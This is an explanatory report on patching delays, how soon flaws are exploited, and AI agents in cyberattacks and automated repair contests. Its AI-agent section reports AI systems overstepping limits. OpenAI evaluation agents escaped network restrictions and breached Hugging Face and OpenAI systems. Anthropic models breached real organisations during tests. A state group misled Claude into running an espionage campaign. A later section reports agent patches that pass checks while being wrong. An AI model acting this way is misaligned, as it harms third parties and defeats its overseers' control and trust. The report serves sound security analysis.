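Among vulnerability instances that were closed, Qualys found a median of 9 days from detection to closure in both of the last two years. Abbasi (2026), who heads Qualys's threat research, concludes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders worked as fast as before but were overwhelmed by volume, since the number of instances grew by 78% in a year. The unchanged median is weak evidence for this because it leaves out the 47 million instances that were still open and, for flaws listed near the end of the period, can include only quick repairs.

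Part of the decline came from owners closing a smaller share of instances before CISA listed the flaws, 12.1% in 2024–25 compared with 16.6% in 2023–24. That 4.5-point difference accounts for more than half of the 8.1-point rise in the share open at day 7. The share open a week after detection rose by only 1.9 points, from 58.3% to 60.2%.

The growth in volume is also hard to interpret because the Qualys report explains it in two ways. One part attributes it partly to covering more organisations, while the appendix says the number of organisations grew only modestly and each had more exposed machines or flaws. Verizon's rise from 11 to 16 flaws per organisation supports the second explanation, though that increase of about 45% is smaller than the 78% growth in volume.

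In each of the four years, 58% to 64% of instances were still open a week after detection. runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026) quotes Verizon's suggestion that this might be an early measurement of the "speed of light" for patching, a theoretical limit on its speed. Qualys, which sells automated patching, argues that only automation can overcome this limit.

The four first-week averages are more likely similar because of how companies schedule their work, which they can change, than because patching can't go faster. The hundred most popular websites all dealt with Heartbleed within two days, and in the latest year Qualys's customers closed 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA had listed them.

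### Why other medians are so different

Some flaws take far longer to patch than the average across many products. In the Qualys data, the median time to patch was 232 days for a flaw in IOS XE, which runs Cisco's network equipment, and 530 days for one in ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs. For a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, the average was 137 days after disclosure, and 15% of the affected systems were unpatched after a year. WinRAR does not update itself. Routers are shared, so restarting one can cut off a whole office.

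*Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), by Tenable, another scanner vendor that contributed data, sorted KEV flaws by type of product. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were unremediated on average, and development tools had the highest share. Qualys's 9% is far lower, perhaps because Qualys counts each affected machine as a separate instance. A browser flaw on a million computers then counts for more than a thousand server flaws that each affect a hundred machines, and browsers usually update themselves.

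Outside observers have reported much slower repair than either Verizon or Qualys. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* reports that Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) found a median repair time of 174 days for KEV flaws and 621 days for others, and that organisations fixed more than 60% of the KEV flaws after CISA's deadline. Those deadlines bind only US federal agencies. Outside observation also covers organisations that have no scanner, but misses the office computers that update themselves every few days.

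For an attacker, the slowest machines matter more than the median, because a worm that tries every address will find the last 9%.

### What administrators do before installing a patch

*Keepers of the Machines* (Li, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 102 system administrators and interviewed 17 about how they handle updates. It divides the work into five stages: learning of an update, deciding whether to install it, preparing, installing it, and dealing with any problems afterwards.

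The first stage, finding out about patches, is laborious because no single source covers all the software an organisation runs. Administrators combine vendors' messages with mailing lists, news sites and alerts from their own tools. They can do this only for software they know they have. According to Qualys, the machines that companies patch last include forgotten servers, remote laptops and equipment that staff bought without telling the IT department.

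The administrators worried most that a patch would break something. In open-source projects, an estimated one in twenty security fixes introduces a new error. Even a correct patch can conflict with a company's other software. Vendors also bundle security fixes with new features, so an administrator who wants only the fix may have to accept other changes too.

To limit the damage from faulty updates, some administrators test them on a separate set of machines. Others install each update on a few ordinary machines first and wait for complaints. Test machines cost money and never match the real ones exactly, while a gradual rollout leaves most machines exposed in the meantime. Administrators also make backups so that they can undo an update, and many install updates at night or at weekends because a restart interrupts people's work.

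The participants volunteered and described their own habits, and administrators who neglect updates may be less willing to talk about them. The study is therefore better evidence of why careful administrators delay updates than of how long delays typically last.

Faster testing may not get a patch installed any sooner if servers restart only on scheduled dates. Suppose a patch comes out on the second Tuesday of the month, as Microsoft's usually do, and a company restarts its servers 18 days later. Cutting testing from ten days to three changes nothing, because the patch still waits until day 18. But if testing takes 20 days, the patch misses that restart and waits about a month for the next one. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) examines this problem and warns against using an average delay to predict when patches will be in place without checking the release calendar.

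Managers may also have to approve the interruption a patch causes, and they usually hear about failed updates more often than about attacks that patches prevented. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) advises organisations with weak security to set a target time for getting critical patches onto every affected machine, and to measure how far they miss it. It also advises them to work out which checks prevent real failures and which persist only through bureaucratic inertia. A company that measures only the median time could easily appear to meet its target while a few devices, such as printers, remain unpatched.

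### Delays in two healthcare organisations

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) uses better records of actual delays. It covers 132 delayed patching tasks over four years in two healthcare organisations and draws on observations of eight teams' meetings.

They found technical, human and organisational causes, but the most common was poor coordination between the people involved. Most delays occurred while teams were installing patches, after much of the assessment and testing was over. A hospital server may have one team for its operating system, another for its database and an outside supplier for the clinical program, and a ward has to agree to the restart. A delay by any one of them can hold up the patch.

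The study included only delayed tasks, so it could not compare them with similar tasks that finished on time. A cause that is common among delayed tasks might be almost as common among punctual ones. Two organisations are also a small sample, and hospitals have more reason than most to avoid interruptions.

Still, if coordination is the main obstacle, faster patch writing will help these organisations very little. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* makes this argument about AI-written patches, which people still have to check, release and install. AI tools could do some of this work, such as testing a patch on a copy of the hospital's software, but staff would still have to decide when a ward can do without its computers.

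### Log4Shell, from library to server

An owner can install a patch only after every supplier in the chain has passed it on. Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, became public in December 2021. Log4j is a Java library that programs use to record events in a log. If an attacker got a program to log a specially written line of text, the library could fetch and run the attacker's code.

The Apache project, which maintains Log4j, released a fix at about the time the news broke, and a further version a few days later because the first fix was incomplete. Google's *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (Wetter and Ringland, 2021) found that more than 35,000 packages depended on the vulnerable code, over 8% of Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages.

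Only about 7,000 of these used Log4j directly. The rest depended on it through one or more other packages. In more than 80% of the affected packages the flaw was more than one level down, and it was often five levels down. The maintainers at each level may have to release a new version before those at the next level can adopt the fix. Nappa and colleagues found a median gap of 11 days between the patches of two programs with the same flawed code. If each of five levels took that long, the fix would take 55 days to pass through them all.

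Companies then had to update the finished products. VMware, which used Log4j in its remote desktop product Horizon, issued fixes in December 2021. In February 2022, about two months after the library was patched, attackers used Log4Shell to break into a US federal agency's unpatched Horizon server, according to a CISA advisory published that November. An administrator who searched the agency's servers for a program called Log4j might have found nothing, because the library was inside Horizon.

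Fixes are often slow to reach Apache's own Java projects. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) found a median of 117 days between a flaw's disclosure and the affected library's first version without it. In the most extreme case, an example package for the data-processing system Storm was still affected by a 2011 flaw after 4,339 days, or nearly 12 years. Maintainers have usually neglected or abandoned such packages, and few people may still use them.

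Large suppliers repeat the patching work for each product. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (2025) reports that Red Hat, which sells Linux and related software, patched over 500 products and nearly 6,000 components on average between 2016 and 2024. Companies that write their own programs have to patch them themselves. Qualys's customers took 266 days on average to close an instance of Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in the widely used Java framework Spring. That was 5.4 times the median, which was therefore about 49 days.

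One machine can also hold two copies of the same flawed code. Eighty of the vulnerabilities that Nappa and colleagues studied were in code shared by two programs. The second program's patch came up to 118 days after the first, and many computers had the patch for one program but not the other. Their owners could believe they had fixed the flaw while an attacker could still exploit it.

### Repairs that never reach a release

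Sometimes a security fix has been written, but no released version contains it. Developers usually make changes first on a project's "main branch", the copy of the code that will become the next big version. Most users run an older release, so somebody has to copy the fix into that release, a step called backporting.

In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca who searches for fixes that developers forgot to backport. Nisimi says he has found thousands of missing backports, including some for serious flaws in well-known projects. This is his own spoken estimate, and some of the flaws may be harmless in the older code.

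He says most of the developers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, since the description of the change often cited a security advisory. But only they know which old versions they still support, and small teams tend to spend their time on new features. Some projects have a label for marking changes to backport, but nobody applies it.

An attacker can read the same public history. Until the repair is released, even owners who install every update promptly get no protection from it, and a scanner that relies on version numbers may report that the latest release is safe. The printer library's repair was released after two weeks, but if a repair were never released, the wait would be indefinite.

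Other flaws become public before a patch exists. Sridharkumar and colleagues report that Li and Paxson found 26.4% of the security problems they studied in open-source projects were still unpatched 30 days after disclosure. Until a patch is released, even an owner with perfect procedures can only switch the software off or find some other protection.

### Factories and abandoned devices

Factories and power plants have stronger reasons to delay patches than offices do. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease et al., 2023) explains that industrial equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers. Operators may have to plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead, and a plant that runs continuously may stop only for major maintenance. The manufacturer may also have to approve an operating-system patch before the plant can install it, because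 an unexpected lag of a fraction of a second could stop a machine or injure someone.

Long-lived machines often keep running software after its support ends. Microsoft stopped free routine patches for Windows 10 in October 2025 but offered extended updates, often for a fee, to customers who enrolled. An owner whose machine-control program works only on Windows 10 must enrol, replace the program, or carry on without patches.

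Other makers stop issuing patches for older devices. In April 2024, CISA listed a flaw in several D-Link storage devices after attackers had begun using it. D-Link no longer supported the devices and did not produce a patch, so CISA told owners to retire and replace them. The survival curve for these devices falls only as people unplug them, which a household may not do while the device still works. If AI tools found another flaw in the same devices, attackers would have a new way in and the maker would have nobody assigned to fix it.

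## How soon flaws are exploited in real attacks

Attackers exploit some flaws long before a patch exists and others years after one is released, but the great majority have no recorded attacks. Published averages for the time to exploit in 2025 range from minus 7 days to 120 days. Both figures can be right because they count from different dates, cover different sets of flaws and use different averaging methods.

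### Minus 7 days and 120 days

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, tracks the mean time to exploit, counted from the vendor's release of a patch to the first attack. A negative number means that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus 7 days for 2025.

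VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of exploitation, reports that the median time from a CVE entry's publication to the earliest such evidence fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026 (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026). *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) treats the publication date as a rough guide to when defenders learn of a flaw.

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found a median of 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5 a year earlier. Rapid7 also counts from publication, but it stops when CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue, which normally happens after the first attack. Rapid7's median is probably shorter than VulnCheck's because it concentrated on newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores. A flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2025 would lengthen VulnCheck's median but not Rapid7's.

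The time to exploit for a single flaw depends on which event is counted. Hewlett Packard Enterprise disclosed a flaw in OneView, its program for managing servers, on 16 December 2025. Techzine's *RondoDox botnet exploits HPE OneView vulnerability on a massive scale* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point detected the first attempts to exploit it on 21 December. On 7 January, Check Point recorded more than 40,000 attempts in under four hours, and CISA listed the flaw the same day. The time to exploit is therefore 5 days if measured to the first known attempt, or 22 if measured to the CISA listing. Check Point only switched on its protection for this flaw on 21 December, so it may have missed earlier attempts.

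### Five invented flaws

One set of flaws can have both a negative mean and a long median. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, and each vendor publishes the CVE entry on the day it releases the patch.

| Product with the flaw | First attack, in days after the patch |
|---|---|
| Office gateway | −420 |
| Mail server | −35 |
| Website plug-in | 80 |
| Label printer | 130 |
| Security camera | 210 |

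The five numbers add up to −35, so their mean is −7 days, which is the mean Mandiant gives for 2025. Their median is 80 days, which is the median VulnCheck gives for early 2026.

Without the gateway, the mean would be 96 days. The mean time from patch to exploitation can be negative only if it includes zero-days. It falls when investigators discover more zero-days, or ones that attackers kept secret for longer, even if attackers take just as long to exploit patched flaws. In *The find-fix asymmetry*, a blog post that reproduces Mandiant's figures, xm4ch1ne (2026) mistakes them for medians and infers that attackers reached the typical exploited flaw before its patch. In the invented data, attackers exploited only two of the five flaws before they were patched.

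If the plug-in's developers repair it quietly and publish the CVE entry 100 days after the patch, the first attack on the plug-in comes on day −20, counted from publication. The median for all five then drops from 80 days to −20 days, even though no attack has happened any sooner.

These averages leave out flaws that nobody exploits. If vendors published another 352 flaws and attackers used none of them, the exploited share would be 5 out of 357, or 1.4%. A survival curve for all 357, showing the share not yet exploited, would level off at 98.6% and never fall to 50%, so the full set would have no median time to exploit.

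Patching still helps even when the mean is negative. An owner who installs every patch within 43 days, Verizon's median for completed repairs, patches the plug-in, the printer and the camera before they are attacked. The patches for the gateway and the mail server come after the first attacks but still keep out anyone who hasn't attacked yet. The three flaws exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days, but other groups began exploiting them later. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, before the patch was released, and three more used it afterwards.

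### Why VulnCheck's median fell

VulnCheck's counts can be turned into shares of all the flaws for which it first found evidence of exploitation in each period.

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | January–June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years after | 10.4% | 11.3% |
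| 2–4 years after | 13.2% | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years after | 12.6% | 11.1% |

In both periods, attackers had exploited about 38% of the flaws within a month of publication. The median fell from 120 days to 80 largely because flaws more than a year old made up a smaller share, 30% instead of 36%. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the fastest attackers had become a third faster.

Among flaws exploited within a month of publication, however, the balance shifted from zero-days to flaws that were already public. In those six months, attackers first used 75 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication, almost as many as the 80 in the whole of 2025. Quick patching helps owners most during this period, because a patch usually exists by then and many machines still lack it.

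VulnCheck found that attackers exploited flaws in security tools, developer tools, device-management software and desktop programs sooner than flaws in other kinds of software. It suggests that these programs attract attackers because they are widely used and provide access inside companies.

### How many flaws attackers use

The 495 flaws equal about 1.4% of the CVE entries published in the same six months. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a ratio of 1.9% for the first half of 2025, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. The ratio fell because the number of CVE entries grew by 45% from one half-year to the next, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%.

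Many of the 495 flaws were old, so the ratio doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a newly published flaw. Of the roughly 35,000 entries published in those months, attackers exploited about 200, or 0.6%, within 31 days, though they may still exploit others later. The equivalent counts were 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, so a large increase in published flaws had not yet produced more early attacks. Of the 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, 14 (1.3%) were on the exploited list, about the same rate as for other flaws.

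More flaws appear to have been exploited in the second half of 2026. By November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its exploited list since the start of the year, according to Clubic (2026), a French technology site. Subtracting the first 495 leaves 868 in about five months, roughly twice the earlier monthly rate. The ratio of exploited to published flaws was still about 1.4%, so both had grown about equally fast. After the summer, VulnCheck also measured a shorter median delay before exploitation. Part of the increase in listed flaws may come from old attacks that have only now been noticed.

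CISA's catalogue has grown more slowly. According to NDTV (2026), the agency confirmed attacks on 245 flaws in 2025 and on 283 by early November 2026, or about three for every 1,000 flaws reported that year. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 335, more than a third above 2025.

The two lists differ because their compilers accept different evidence and have different duties. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the newly exploited flaws against its decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of these. Ryan Dewhurst, who runs a competing list called KEVIntel, says in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026) that a CISA listing is strong evidence. But he warns private companies that the catalogue is incomplete and tilted towards US federal agencies. A June 2026 directive gives those agencies three days to deal with an exploited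 flaw if attackers can automate the attack and the affected machine is exposed to the internet.

### Attacks that come to light later

A measured time to exploit ends at the first known attack, which may not be the first attack. In April 2026, researchers at the security company Forescout published several flaws in devices that connect older equipment to a network. They later searched the logs of their honeypots, which are decoy machines that record what intruders do, and found that someone had exploited one of the flaws, in a Lantronix device, two weeks before publication, as ITPro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them* reports. Lantronix had already released a patch, and the attacker may have worked out the flaw from that. The time to exploit is therefore positive if measured from the patch and negative if measured from Forescout's publication.

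Amazon made a similar discovery about two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web. PHP's developers announced and patched the flaws on 21 October 2026. Amazon then found that its decoys had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). Amazon could not explain how the attacker had learned of the flaws.

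An attempt may also fail. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), a security company's blog post, reports that attempts on the PHP flaws were widespread but confirmed break-ins were much rarer. An exploit that works on one server seldom works on the next, because the program is arranged differently in memory. One campaign did take over 24 firewalls whose management pages run on PHP. The time to exploit is minus 4 days when measured to the first attempt, but the first successful break-in may have come after the patch.

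Dewhurst's team often finds that apparent exploitation is only noise. People give a language model the few published details of a flaw and ask it for an exploit, and the resulting code makes the evidence harder to interpret. Conversely, Dewhurst has seen vendors deny that anyone had exploited a flaw while their own notices listed traces from real incidents.

The longer an attack stays hidden, the harder it is to work out when it began. One type of malware in Mandiant's investigations stayed on network equipment for nearly 400 days, but organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90. By the time investigators arrive, the logs showing how the intruder got in are gone, so statistics on exploited flaws may never include the one the intruder used.

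Late discovery makes the measured time to exploit too long and the exploited share too low. Better detection would shorten VulnCheck's median even if attackers got no faster. The choice of what to monitor also affects the list. Content management systems, the programs that run many websites, accounted for a third of the flaws newly exploited in early 2026. VulnCheck links the higher counts since 2024 to companies that began assigning CVE numbers to WordPress plug-in flaws on a large scale. One of them, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation for 70 of the 495 flaws, more than any other organisation.

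### A refrigeration controller, probed within two hours

VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. One of VulnCheck's decoys recorded an attempt to exploit them 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, Clubic reports. Attackers are using two of the 14. One of the flaws lets an attacker take full control of the device with a single request and no password.

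Faster patching could not have helped the owners because Copeland, which sells the controllers, stopped issuing fixes for them in March. Owners can only take the controllers off the public internet, put them behind a protected connection and plan to replace them. In Rescorla's terms, publication brought the risk of public attacks without a patch to limit them, although it also warned owners to disconnect.

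An attempt on a decoy doesn't prove that anyone took over a shop's refrigerators that quickly. VulnCheck attributes the attempts it saw to opportunists and considers them unrelated to the sabotage of refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets, which France blames on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

Attackers probably reached a related model, the XWEB PRO, through a much older flaw. In November, the security company SecurityScorecard noticed somebody using several of these controllers to send spam or relay other people's traffic. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026), the company thinks the attackers probably got past the login page using a flaw that CISA had announced in February, though it has only low to medium confidence in its overall findings. If it is right, owners had at most about nine months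 to act. The hijacking may have started unnoticed before November, since nobody watches these controllers as closely as an office computer.

The same spread appears in web software. React2Shell, a flaw in a popular set of tools for building websites, became public on 3 December 2025. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, reconstructs the attacks on one server. An attacker installed a program that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense on the afternoon of 5 December, so even CISA's three-day deadline would have been too late for this server. Other attackers added back doors the next day. The owner learned of the intrusion late on 7 December, when a user reported that somebody had replaced the website with a warning to patch the flaw. Suspicious requests had come from more than 100 addresses in those three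 days.

By contrast, VulnCheck first recorded an attack on a flaw in Node-RED, a programming tool in some Siemens industrial products, on 30 October 2026, more than two months after Siemens disclosed the flaw. Attempts to exploit old and new flaws in six other products came from the same address, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Node-RED flaw to deploy Linux bot and backdoors (CVE-2026-58115)* (2026). This was ordinary automated scanning, which can try several known flaws without a language model.

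### How intruders get in

Patches can prevent only the break-ins that begin with a flaw. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), 31% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 data began with an exploited flaw, making exploitation the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon's researchers attributed the rise more to organisations' growing difficulty keeping up with patches than to AI, though they expected new models to make the problem worse. Their data end too early to cover the AI agents of 2026.

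Mandiant found almost the same share, 32%, among the 2025 intrusions whose starting point it could identify, but in its data exploitation had been the most common starting point for six years running. Telephone deception came second with 11%. In Rapid7's investigations, accounts without multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) were behind 43.9% of incidents. The companies serve different customers and classify incidents differently, so these percentages can't be combined into one ranking.

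Even if every organisation had installed every patch on the day of its release, about two-thirds of the breaches in Verizon's data could still have begun the same way. Some of the remaining third started with zero-days. Mandiant declined to call 2025 the year AI directly caused breaches, and traced most successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

Attackers increasingly exploit flaws to steal passwords and access keys. Requests aimed at stealing them made up about 1% of the exploitation that VulnCheck's decoys recorded in January 2026 and 25% to 35% in September and October, according to Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026). Medium-severity flaws made up 6% of those used this way but accounted for 23% of the requests. Some flaws only let an attacker read files, but the files may contain the keys to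 a company's cloud account. As with Heartbleed, patching the flaw afterwards doesn't cancel a stolen key.

### Intrusions by AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an espionage campaign that used its model Claude. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group persuaded Claude that it worked for a security firm carrying out defensive tests. Claude then performed 80% to 90% of the operation independently against about 30 companies and government agencies, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

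That percentage measures how much human work the agent replaced, not how difficult the break-ins were or how many depended on missing patches. Anthropic later judged that the campaign stood out for the software around the model, which let it link the stages of an attack without a person. If agents mainly reduce labour, an attacker can try more targets, including organisations that were previously too small to be worth the effort.

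Written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who used similar methods against Asian technology firms. The attacker's agent stored what it learned about a target and used this to choose its next tool.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards during an evaluation breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) report in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* that the agents used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions, then compromised OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's servers while looking for solutions to the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

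Faster patching would not have stopped the agents from getting around the restrictions, because nobody had reported the flaw and so owners had no patch to install. The breach is also the clearest real case of agents doing something that a worm with a fixed set of exploits cannot do. However, it involved far more computing power and fewer restrictions than most criminals have, and no outsider planned it.

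At the end of that July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The testers had set up the evaluations incorrectly. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. A fully patched machine can still run such a package, so protection depends on checking what the machine downloads and keeping the test environment closed.

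### ARTEX

Criminals and spies have since adopted ARTEX, a free, ready-made program for testing an organisation's security, which a developer released in July 2026. It directs several AI agents and connects them to a language model of the user's choice. On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had used it since at least August. Inexpensive Chinese models, mainly from DeepSeek, were the most common choice in the attackers' copies that investigators examined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

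In the fastest intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026). This time is measured from when the attacker picks a target, so it is not a time to exploit, and the weakness may have existed for years.

In the best-documented cases, the main problem was weak control over logins and credentials rather than missing patches. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions that lacked multifactor authentication. In October, attackers tried to enter the Microsoft accounts of customers of the backup service ConnectWise. They used compromised application identities from the service, which are the credentials one program uses to log in to another, and revoking these would have helped more than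 any patch.

In the ConnectWise attack, the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals* (2026). The security company Huntress found that they had compromised at least 162 of these, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Some accounts wrongly say that the attackers gained access to all of the more than 2,250 environments.

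Reports also differ on how many targets were breached by Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX. iAfrica reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 200 targeted organisations, at least nine of which the group compromised. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) cites CrowdStrike for about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The figure of 140 may count individual systems, or attempts. If nine is closer to the truth, the group is known to have compromised fewer than one in twenty of the organisations it targeted, but that may be enough for a group that can attack 200 at once.

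Amazon's decoys captured records of ARTEX agents at work between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, the agents searched for keys to commercial AI models and used the stolen keys to get computing for further searches. Amazon was only moderately confident that ARTEX was responsible, and it could not confirm the agents' reports of success against other people's systems.

The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a paid version still circulate. The FBI considers the tool particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and the software behind mobile apps. Faster patching may help more with these systems than in the Korean and ConnectWise cases, if the owner knows the system exists and somebody still maintains its software.

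## Controlled tests of AI agents that find, exploit and repair flaws

AI agents can now find most of the flaws that testers plant in real software, and the best of them can take over a well-protected simulated network without human help. Their repairs are less reliable, and many are wrong despite passing every automatic check. None of these tests measures whether repairs are installed on the machines that need them.

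### What the testers fix in advance

Records of real attacks rarely show how long an agent worked, how often it failed or how much a person helped. In a controlled test, researchers choose the program, the agent's tools, the time limit, the budget and the check for success beforehand, and can then give another model the same task.

A test on the printer's picture library might give an agent the 2025 version of the code, three hours and $50. To prove it has found the flaw, the agent must produce a picture that crashes the library. To exploit the flaw, it must take control of the printer, which is harder than crashing the library. To repair the flaw, it must change the code so that the picture does no harm and ordinary labels still print. An agent can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others, so researchers score them separately.

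Results also depend on the information the agent starts with. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, describes a 2024 test in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 recently disclosed flaws when it had their CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them, when it had to find the flaws first. ExploitBench, a test used in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), always supplies the flaw, so a high score does not show that a model can find one.

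Even two tests of the same skill can produce very different scores. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collects the best published scores as of February 2026. The top score was 12.9% on one test of finding flaws and 77.8% on another. Those scores are now out of date, but a percentage still means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were.

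### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software with no human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and up to $50,000 on language models.

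According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and repaired 25%. The 68% is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those found. The systems repaired 80% of the 54 flaws they found. Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70.

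The systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code and also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11 of these. In their analysis of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 real flaws and 12 patches.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including proof that a flaw exists or a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in all and repaired 54 planted and real flaws, which is about $6,600 per repaired flaw, before the cost of building the systems.

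The scoring favoured defence, with up to six points for a repair and up to two for proof of a flaw. A submission at the last minute earned half as much as an immediate one. The proof was an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. Teams did not have to turn a flaw into a working attack, so the results do not measure how well these systems could exploit what they found.

Some of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, under laboratory conditions, and it found 34 of the 63. But the contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Fourteen of these were in Java programs, where an input often has to follow a strict format to reach the flaw. A fuzzer's random changes to a file seldom produce such an input, while a language model can read the code and work out the format.

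Reliability decided much of the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points against the runner-up's 219.4, mostly because its system kept working after its closest rivals' systems had stopped. Another system proved the same flaw more than 1,200 times, exhausted its resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

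The finalists then turned to software in everyday use, where they had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

### Repairs that pass the tests and are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave two simpler agents the 63 planted flaws, each with an input that triggered it. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A patch passed the automatic checks if the program built, the harmful input no longer worked, and the existing tests of normal behaviour succeeded. Two people then reviewed the patches that passed.

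Among repairs that had passed the automatic checks, 20 of 53 (37.7%) from Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, were wrong, as were 26 of 57 (45.6%) from a small agent designed for security repairs.

An agent could, for example, make the printer library reject pictures that are exactly 65,536 dots wide. The original attack would fail and the test labels would still print, but an attacker could get around the repair just by changing the width. Or the agent could reject every picture more than 1,000 dots wide or high. That would make the library safe but stop the company from printing large labels that nobody had included in the tests.

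The reviewers found that some patches for endless loops only stopped the loop after a fixed number of rounds and left its cause in place. Others introduced new errors. One patch to an image library removed the crash but gave some images the wrong colours at their edges. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program used more and more of it.

The accuracy of the finalists' patches varied widely. Team Atlanta's were correct 83.8% of the time, and the other teams with published rates ranged from 23.3% to 100%. The team with the 100% rate tested each patched program with a fuzzer for five minutes before submitting. Zhang and colleagues think that both its strict filtering and the particular flaws it happened to repair helped.

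Human developers make such mistakes too. Li and Paxson estimated that 7% of fixes were incomplete and 5% introduced a new error. These rates are much lower than those for the two simple agents, but they describe patches that developers had already accepted. A fair comparison would use AI-written patches that a maintainer has reviewed.

That review costs more than generating the patches. The two agents together used about $340 of language-model time, while checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks. If an agent sends a project ten times as many patches, someone has to do ten times as much checking or accept more bad repairs.

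### Flaws that no model could have read about

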